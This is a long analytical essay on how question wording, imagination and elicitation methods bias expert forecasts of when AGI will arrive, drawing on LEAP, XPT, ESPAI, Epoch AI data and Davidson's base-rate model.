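The institute's report at first described the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This would have been a mistake even with a perfect set of scenarios. Panelists had predicted a share of votes, and Bouchard pointed out that this isn't a probability. Forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

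Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average expected share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects, on average, that 24% of colleagues will judge progress to be rapid. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 24% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid. Both answer 24%, despite their different forecasts of progress. The first panelist might also answer 10%, the share they consider most likely, instead of the average.

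At least one forecaster on the panel said in the discussion under Bouchard's post that they had misunderstood the question in this way. Some of the answers are therefore likely to be probabilities and others vote shares, and nobody can tell which are which. The institute had corrected the report by 2 December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

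The institute asked about votes so that it could reward accurate predictions. People in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. LEAP's question about AGI also relies on the panel's opinion, but it avoids the mistake by setting a threshold. A forecaster can give a probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists by a given date.

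### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest known effect of answer format on judgments about AI comes from a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. According to Bouchard, respondents who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others saw the odds of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, so the first group's median was 750,000 times as high. Grace and colleagues, who cite the same survey, say the question was about the risk from AI.

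The two versions differed in both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Each could have a large effect. People usually write percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. Examples such as lightning strikes could lead people to think of extinction as another rare accident and choose a similarly low probability.

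A slight pull towards equal shares could also produce the 5%. With a yes-or-no question and *k* = 0.9, someone who believes the risk is practically zero reports

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%

If so, the median graduate thought extinction extremely unlikely, and the 5% answer was mostly an effect of the format. It is equally possible that the graduates had no firm belief and gave whatever answer each version suggested. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

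AI experts may be much less affected. Grace and colleagues suggest that subject knowledge and mathematical training would protect their respondents to some extent. Many experts have also thought about the question before, so they have less need to infer an answer from its wording. In another study by the same institute, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, so practiced forecasters are willing to use numbers well below 1%. In ESPAI, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If familiarity with small probabilities lowered people's estimates, these researchers should have given lower ones. This is weak evidence, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about its risks.

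Most timeline questions also concern much larger probabilities. A panelist who gives a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 would probably say about "1 in 5" if asked for odds, unless the survey first listed rare events such as lightning strikes and plane crashes. The format could matter more for options that many people consider almost impossible, such as AGI never arriving. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, a researcher who enters 1% for "never" may mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

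## Is late arrival or early arrival harder to picture?

Answer options can affect anyone who takes a survey, but imagination can distort a forecast only if the forecaster relies on it (premise 1). That reliance makes the forecast too early only if late arrival is harder to imagine than early arrival (premise 3). Forecasters' written reasons provide some evidence on premise 1. Premise 3 has good arguments on both sides, along with a short record of forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

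### What forecasters write down

LEAP panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three waves. Murphy and colleagues compared the reasons behind high and low forecasts on each question.

Panelists who expected fast progress often extended a measured trend. One expert noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had been rising by about five points every couple of months. Another pointed out that Waymo's driverless taxi service was more than doubling every year. Panelists who expected slow progress often argued that growth levels off after a steep rise, or that energy and data would run short. Others used base rates, doubting that AI would soon solve another Millennium Prize Problem because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute listed them.

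Most of these arguments contain no sequence of events leading to a date, so they aren't scenarios. Some panelists did describe scenarios, such as a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, or a contest between countries to supply AI with electricity. This supports the weak form of premise 1, that forecasters partly rely on scenarios. Written reasons are an imperfect guide, though, because people can choose a number by feel and justify it afterwards. The questions also stopped at 2040, so no panelist had to explain what would delay AGI until 2085.

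One expert expected slow change because the economy probably contains thousands of bottlenecks that will become visible only when everything around them speeds up. According to premise 3, forecasters neglect obstacles they can't describe in advance, but this expert allowed for them.

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to use their imagination. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast coding automation from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend to the level they would expect from an automated coder. Suppose that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and that the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. Engineers will then be 5 times as fast after 18 months and 33 times as fast after three years. The trend doesn't show which of these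 speeds would let a company do without its engineers, so the forecaster has to picture how such a company would work.

### Explaining a date and picturing it

A full scenario for AGI includes the route to it, life in the meantime and the world afterwards. The arrival date affects how hard each part is to imagine.

| Part of the scenario | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2085 |
|---|---|---|
| The route | Easier: existing companies improve existing systems | Harder: something blocks progress for decades, then stops blocking it |
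| Life in the meantime | Easy: a few years much like the last few | Easy, if each year resembles the one before |
| The world afterwards | Hard, and the forecaster may have to live in it | Hard, but the forecaster can leave it vague |

Premise 3 is right that the route to late arrival is harder to explain, and the rival claim is right that the world after early arrival feels less familiar. People will give late arrival too little probability if they judge a date by how well they can explain it, and will underestimate early arrival if they judge by how familiar the picture feels. The experiments on imagination haven't settled whether ease of explanation or familiarity matters more.

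Forecasters may differ in which they find harder to picture. An engineer who spends every week planning next year's models has a detailed route to AGI in mind, while someone outside the industry may compare the idea with ordinary life. One LEAP expert called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". This could be a considered view of the evidence or a feeling that such a world can't be real.

Late arrival feels familiar partly because people picture it inaccurately. Even by 2035, today's leading AI companies could have collapsed, and mass unemployment or a war over Taiwan could have changed politics. A forecaster who pictures 2084 as the present day with better phones leaves out six decades of such changes. But nothing in the experiments suggests that a picture has to be accurate to raise a probability estimate.

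### Accepting an argument without expecting the event

Early arrival has detailed published scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, but a reader can follow one step by step and still not expect it to happen. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, described this gap in a 2023 essay. He took the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic seriously, but had trouble imagining what AGI would be like. He pictured nuclear war as flames and charred cities, but for AI he came up with "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. He met many others who accepted the argument intellectually but still had a gut expectation that things would stay normal.

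Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, but the latest ones still surprised him when he tried them. Part of him reacted as if they had only just become real. He had also failed to imagine that people would simply talk to a smart AI, though he had already spoken to Siri.

Probability theory offers a way to detect this kind of error. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Carlsmith points out that nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will double. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will raise her estimate to 20% after seeing next year's models. Her expected probability is then at least 12%, so 10% is already too low. If a forecaster moves their dates earlier every time a new model performs roughly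 as they expected, they have probably been underestimating the chance of early arrival.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in response to a real surprise, a measured acceleration that they called "very unexpected".

Carlsmith's essay reports only his own reactions, and it concerns the risk of catastrophe, not dates. The difficulty he describes applies to AGI in any year, so it could lower a forecaster's probability for 2085 as well as 2029 and raise their probability that AGI never arrives. The effect is probably larger for early dates, because a forecaster considering a distant date can put off thinking about what AGI will be like.

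### Always 15 to 25 years away

If very early and very late dates are both hard to believe, forecasts should cluster in between. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported such a pattern in *How We're Predicting AI*. They analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, out of a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

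The evidence for the pattern is thin. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the data that excludes duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about general AI, leaving only 65 predictions. In this version, the number of years people expected to wait was only weakly correlated with when they made the prediction (0.13). The pattern implies this, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the expected waits would probably look similar anyway. The median wait was 30 years, which is outside the supposed range.

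The people in the database may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts found that predictions in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* says this finding rested on an error.

Recent forecasts have put AGI fewer and fewer years away. In ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was once 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, seven years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. If forecasters merely chose a comfortable middle distance, these figures would have changed much less.

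### The case for wide forecasts

Forecasters who distrust their own imagination can draw on other people's. Well-informed people expect AGI in very different decades, and anyone who gives one of those decades almost no probability has to believe that the people who expect AGI then are almost certainly wrong.

Suppose that Anna, one of the two imaginary forecasters in the first section, decides that Ben is as likely to be right as she is. She gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2060 or never, and he gives 45%. The average is about 33%, and Anna can adopt it without imagining any late scenario.

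Many forecasters already give wide ranges. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI and other dangers. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' date was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

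A wide forecast isn't necessarily accurate. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance don't happen 20% of the time. Mixing forecasts also can't remove an error that all the forecasters share (premise 4).

### Forecasts that people can now check

The 2022 tournament is one of the best tests of AI forecasts because participants made their predictions before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

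| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Fast progress in language models contributed to all four results, so counting them as one large surprise is fairer than treating them as independent. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With a shared cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures.

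The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Forecasters may tend to predict moderate change, and so underestimate fast technologies and overestimate slow ones. The carbon capture forecasts count against the idea that they find all rapid change hard to imagine.

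LEAP's forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment under the post notes that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the previous leaders had solved one, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

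The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the end-of-2026 forecasts of task length, described in the first section, had nearly come true within three weeks of the survey's opening in April. By then the record had risen from 1.5 hours to just over 3 hours. On FrontierMath, the median expert in 2025 forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

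### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The figure was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

ESPAI respondents had expected a much longer wait. In the 2023 round, they put a problem of this kind 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd gives a median of about 2054 for the round a year later.

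An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, so this result alone doesn't prove the LEAP forecast wrong. Some panelists also gave low numbers because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026, for example, can't win before September 2028.

Other panelists doubted that AI could do the work at all. They wrote that these problems need new concepts and original thinking, and one specialist saw no sign of such creativity in current systems. These doubts are the nearest thing in the record to a failure to imagine early success, but they were also a reasonable reading of what AI could do in 2025.

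Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He expected his company and a team of mathematicians to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, in 12 to 18 months. The problem was solved only slightly later than he expected, although another company published the solution. Many panelists with low forecasts ignored or dismissed his claim. Todd's broader review suggests that such claims deserved more weight, since events that AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

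### A group whose forecasts were about right

People who expect AGI soon have made better forecasts of test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, made about a year earlier. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
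|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

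The reasons forecasters gave for their Cybench predictions allow a small comparison between stories and trends. Some wrote only that the test would be hard and didn't extend the earlier scores. Others reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. That story was plausible, but it led them to forecast too little progress. Extending a trend could also produce a forecast that was too low. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

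### Other reasons for low forecasts

Overall, the record fits the rival claim that people underestimate the probability of rapid progress. But several causes unrelated to imagination would produce the same errors.

Caution is one reason forecasters can underestimate AI progress. Todd, who is also a LEAP panelist, explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it gives forecasts that are too low whenever the fast trend continues. Todd also misread the scale of test scores. He had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, but it is a doubling, so the comparable rise is from 10% to 20%.

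Old data also lowered some forecasts. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same research implies about 4%.

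A forecast of AI's score in 2030 can also be proved too low years early, if AI reaches that score ahead of time, but it can't be proved too high until 2030 is over. An early review will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if half the forecasts eventually prove too high. The survey for 2025 avoids this problem because every question had the same deadline. Its results are more mixed than LEAP's, though that could also be because its respondents expected faster progress than most people do.

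Forecasts of slow change have sometimes been correct. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. People who pictured things carrying on much as usual have so far been right about the economy, even though they underestimated the technology.

### What short-term accuracy can't test

Anna and Ben give the same probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2045, and their forecasts differ only later. Nothing that happens before 2045 can therefore show which of them is right about the years after 2060.

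In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about test scores but disagree about how much they can infer from them about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

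Recent forecasting errors can still affect a timeline. If progress is consistently 1.5 times as fast as a forecaster assumed, an arrival date 60 years away moves to 40 years away, and some of the probability on late dates moves earlier too. But the probability of a permanent ban, or of a technical barrier that nobody overcomes, doesn't shrink just because today's systems are improving quickly.

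## Do structured elicitation methods correct the error?

Nobody can yet check whether forecasters give late arrival enough probability, but a better way of asking might still reduce the error. Premise 4 is that the usual ways of collecting and combining forecasts don't correct it. Structured elicitation means asking experts for probabilities using a set procedure designed to reduce known errors of judgment. Such a procedure can make a forecaster's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. To show that it improves accuracy, researchers have to randomly assign forecasters to use it or not, then compare both groups' forecasts with what happened.

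### Explaining more than one outcome

People who explain why something might happen become more confident that it will. An obvious remedy is to have them also explain a different outcome. Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this in three experiments in *Multiple Explanation*. In one, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division early in the 1993 season. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these also explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the Expos' chance of winning the division.

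| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by one plausible rival removed most or all of the effect, but explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that the fans expected to finish last, made little difference. A weak alternative may even strengthen belief in the first explanation, as later research on legal arguments found.

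This is a serious limitation for AGI forecasts. An expert who explains how AGI could arrive in 2029 and then how it could arrive in 2085 will correct little of the error if the second story seems as far-fetched as a Marlins title. According to premise 3, stories of late arrival usually do seem far-fetched, so the remedy may fail where forecasters most need it.

Two other results suggest ways around the problem. Fans who chose which second team to explain corrected their estimates as fully as those who had to explain a Cardinals win, so a survey could let experts choose the late scenario they find most believable. The second explanation doesn't have to contradict the first. In an experiment with 548 students, explaining a narrow win by a football team and then a large win by the same team removed the bias towards that team. Hirt and Markman argue that a second explanation makes people realise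 the outcome is hard to predict, which prompts them to consider further possibilities. If so, even explaining how AGI could arrive in 2029 and then how it could arrive in 2035 might help.

However, undoing the effect of an explanation doesn't make an estimate accurate. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos 46%, but on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. Giving the Phillies 46% as well would have left only 8% for the other five teams, four of which they ranked no more than about two places below the Phillies. Their estimate for the Expos was therefore probably too high, and the second explanation only brought other people's estimates back to it. For AGI, the equivalent estimate is an ordinary survey answer, whose accuracy is in doubt.

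Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, looked for side effects of asking people for more than one explanation. Students read a short case about employee theft at a fast-food chain and gave either one or two explanations. In the first experiment, with 204 students, those who gave two were less willing to act without more information, and the detail of their second explanation led them to ask more questions on a wider range of topics.

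How the researchers asked for the second explanation also mattered. Some students gave one explanation and then had to imagine that it was wrong. Others knew from the start that they should develop two good ones. The second group was more confident in its second explanation and wanted less additional information. Having two good explanations can apparently make people feel they know enough. A panelist who has written one story about early AGI and one about late AGI might likewise stop before thinking of a third. The case had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either method led to better judgments.

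### Scenario exercises

Scenario exercises go further and have people develop several detailed futures. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing one on political experts as part of a forecasting study that ran for almost 20 years. The experts he called "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, made more accurate forecasts than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

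*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) describes an exercise in which experts judged whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When the experts answered this simple question, their probabilities added up to 100%. They then judged detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

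This is the unpacking effect again, now in professional forecasters, and it was largest in the foxes, who forecast best. A plausible reason is that foxes took every scenario seriously, while a hedgehog who is sure that Quebec will stay in Canada can dismiss the scenarios in which it leaves, however many there are.

The exercise also had lasting effects. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs who learned of their inconsistency tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to move towards the probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins reports that the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs after adjusting their answers to add up to 100%. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy, but the evidence does not support the hope that they improve it.

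LeCompte also reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more when the scenario involved change than when things stayed the same. An exercise might therefore favour early AGI over a long stagnation even if it describes both in equal detail. But a war or treaty that delays AGI is also a change, so the bias would not always favour early dates.

Developing several scenarios doesn't guarantee people will weigh them evenly. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) discuss scenarios about AI in national security planning, and warn that planners with several scenarios can still fix on one. They also note that exotic scenarios can draw attention away from ordinary ones. By one count they cite, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios RAND wrote in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely.

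Their advice is to change as little about the world as possible and to avoid major disruptions to technological trends. They would avoid assuming machine learning approaches that don't yet exist. This keeps scenarios realistic, but it would exclude many of the unusual routes to AGI. A forecaster who followed this advice in 2020 would have left out every method that researchers have invented since. The same rule would exclude an AGI that arrives in 2085 by a method nobody has thought of yet.

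### Making the parts add up

When a forecaster's probabilities add up to more than 100%, an analyst can divide each one by the total. This corrects the sum, but it corrects the individual probabilities only if the forecaster inflated all of them by the same factor. Suppose the evidence justifies a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, a 30% chance between 2036 and 2060, and a 30% chance of later or never. The table shows how dividing by the total changes the estimates of two forecasters who judge each period separately.

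| | By 2035 | 2036 to 2060 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates every period by half | 60% | 45% | 45% | 150% |
| The same answers, rescaled | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Inflates only the first two periods | 60% | 45% | 30% | 135% |
| The same answers, rescaled | 44% | 33% | 22% | 100% |

The second forecaster overestimates the probability of arrival in periods that come with vivid stories. After rescaling, the answers look as orderly as the first forecaster's, but the probability of late arrival has fallen by eight points.

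Rescaling can also introduce an error if the question divides one outcome more finely than another. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2060 and a 40% chance of later or never, but adds five points to each outcome listed in a survey. One survey divides "by 2060" into six equally likely routes and leaves "later or never" whole. The forecaster gives 15% to each route and 45% to "later or never", which rescales to 33%. Another survey divides "later or never" into four equally likely causes and leaves "by 2060" whole. The forecaster gives 15% to each cause and 65% to "by 2060", so "later or never" rescales to 48%. If Tetlock's scenarios divided some outcomes more finely than others, this could explain why rescaling made the foxes less accurate.

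An analyst could leave the answers uncorrected and give more weight to forecasters whose original answers were consistent, on the assumption that these people are more careful or know more. In the Quebec exercise, this would have favoured the worse forecasters, because the foxes forecast better but were less consistent. The method may work better on simple questions, where a total far from 100% is more likely to come from carelessness than from thinking hard about each scenario.

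Neither rescaling answers nor weighting them by consistency detects that an expert has overlooked many causes of a long delay, because the expert's answers can still add up to 100%. If they do, rescaling leaves them unchanged and weighting by consistency gives them full weight.

### Training and working in groups

The strongest evidence that a procedure can improve accuracy comes from the tournament in which most of LEAP's superforecasters earned that title. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, in which people forecast 199 political and economic events. The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to different kinds of training and different ways of working together.

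Two kinds of training, each about 45 minutes long, addressed the errors that matter for AGI timelines. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and letting the probabilities of alternatives sum to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from similar past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

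Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The next table gives the average scores from the first year. The first number in each cell is for forecasts made in a question's first week, and the second is for those made in its last week.

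| Training | Working alone | Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | In a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44, 0.31 | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41, 0.29 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40, 0.29 | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.35, 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The benefit of scenario training is compatible with Tetlock's result because the training taught a general skill and warned against inflated totals, whereas Tetlock's exercise had experts judge a long list of scenarios.

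Probability training was the better of the two methods, and it depends less on imagination. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how it kept working for Chang and colleagues (2016), who trained forecasters for less than an hour a year over four years. Collins calls this a rare exception to the general finding that training people out of their biases does little to improve their decisions.

The benefit of teams is harder to apply to AGI. Among people without training, team members scored only 0.02 better than people working alone in the first week of a question, but 0.09 better in the last week. Team members shared news articles, which presumably become more useful as the deadline approaches. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2085 is decades from its deadline, so the smaller first-week benefit is the more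 relevant one.

Skill on geopolitical questions doesn't guarantee skill on AI questions either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts did to AI results that were soon achieved. Past cases may even have misled them, since few earlier technologies had advanced as quickly as AI.

Several group procedures combine private estimates with discussion. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often for several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question, estimate privately, discuss why their estimates differ, and then estimate again in private. The organisers average the second estimates. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts record their own judgments, and a facilitator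 then helps them agree on the probabilities that an impartial observer would give after hearing the discussion.

The tournament tested the main components of these procedures, though not the procedures themselves. Seeing other people's forecasts, as in Delphi, improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it further. Tetlock's book, as Collins summarises it, also cites earlier research in which Delphi improved on simple averages.

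Discussion could correct one form of neglect that averaging can't. Suppose five experts each know of a different cause of long delay that should add five percentage points to the probability of late arrival, and none has thought of the other four. Each gives late arrival 5%, so the average is 5%. If they share their reasons, they can all see that the total should be 25%. But they gain nothing if they have all thought of the same cause and missed the same four. Mellers and colleagues also note that groups tend not to seek out information that only some members have. Collecting everyone's reasons in writing before the discussion, as Delphi does, should help. The experts could pool their reasons for early arrival in the same way, so discussion has no built-in tendency to move dates later.

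### Starting from base rates

A forecaster can avoid scenarios almost entirely by asking how often similar efforts succeed. Tom Davidson developed such a method in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. The method calculates the probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year.

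In its simplest version, every year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses the year in which serious research began and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance that the first year of research would succeed. Each year without AGI then lowers the estimate. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

P(next year) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

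The number *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates this with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the probability falls to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10. A higher *v* therefore represents more confidence in the original estimate.

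Davidson mostly uses *v* = 1, which makes it easy to calculate the chance over several years. The chance that the next year fails is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the chance that the year after also fails is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies these fractions, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

P(AGI within *m* years) = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300. By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the field will have gone 70 years without it, and the formula gives the following results for Davidson's favoured range of first-trial probabilities.

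| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by the end of 2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1% | 6% | 94% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 17% | 83% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 30% | 70% |

Even the highest of these first-trial probabilities leaves 70% for "later or never", compared with the 20% that LEAP's experts gave. Nobody had to picture the world of 2085 to get the 70% figure, so difficulty imagining late arrival can't have lowered it. But the gap between 70% and 20% doesn't measure the experts' error, because the model leaves out everything people know about how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made the model's near-term probabilities too high, since AI systems were far less capable than AGI. After the progress of the past five years, it more likely makes them too low.

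The forecaster must still use judgment to choose the inputs. The most important input is the first-trial probability, which Davidson bases on several groups of comparable cases. One group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to develop. Davidson lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Such lists are open to the availability effect, because people remember successful projects more easily than abandoned ones. Davidson calls all the arguments based on these groups fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from the resulting estimates by a factor of three or more.

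The estimate also depends on the chosen start date. Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%, because fewer failures are counted.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the total amount of research so far, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of a year. Both have been growing quickly, so the coming years contain many more trials than they would if each year counted as one. The central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Davidson combines the three versions and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, which results in an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

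Davidson set these weights by intuition, and sometimes chose inputs partly by whether the resulting dates seemed reasonable. This is a sensible check on a simple model, but it can bring back the bias the method was supposed to avoid. If late arrival seems unreasonable only because it is hard to picture, a forecaster who adjusts the inputs until the dates look right will still assign too little probability to late dates.

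The method is meant to give a starting point, which the forecaster then updates on other evidence. A forecaster who starts with the 3% chance of AGI by 2036, and thinks recent progress is five times as likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't, would raise the probability to about 12%. If the forecaster thinks recent progress is twenty times as likely, the probability rises to about 35%. To choose between five and twenty, the forecaster has to judge how probable today's AI systems would be if AGI were still many decades away, which again requires imagining a long delay.

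### What analysts do with survey answers

ESPAI assigns its question wordings at random, so its researchers know that wording changes the dates, but not which wording produces the more accurate forecast. An analyst still has to decide what to do with answers that disagree.

In his reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers, with equal weight for each wording. He does this partly because readers who see two dates tend to quote whichever suits them. He also takes the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. The table compares his result with the original HLMI forecast, which uses the survey team's method.

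| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

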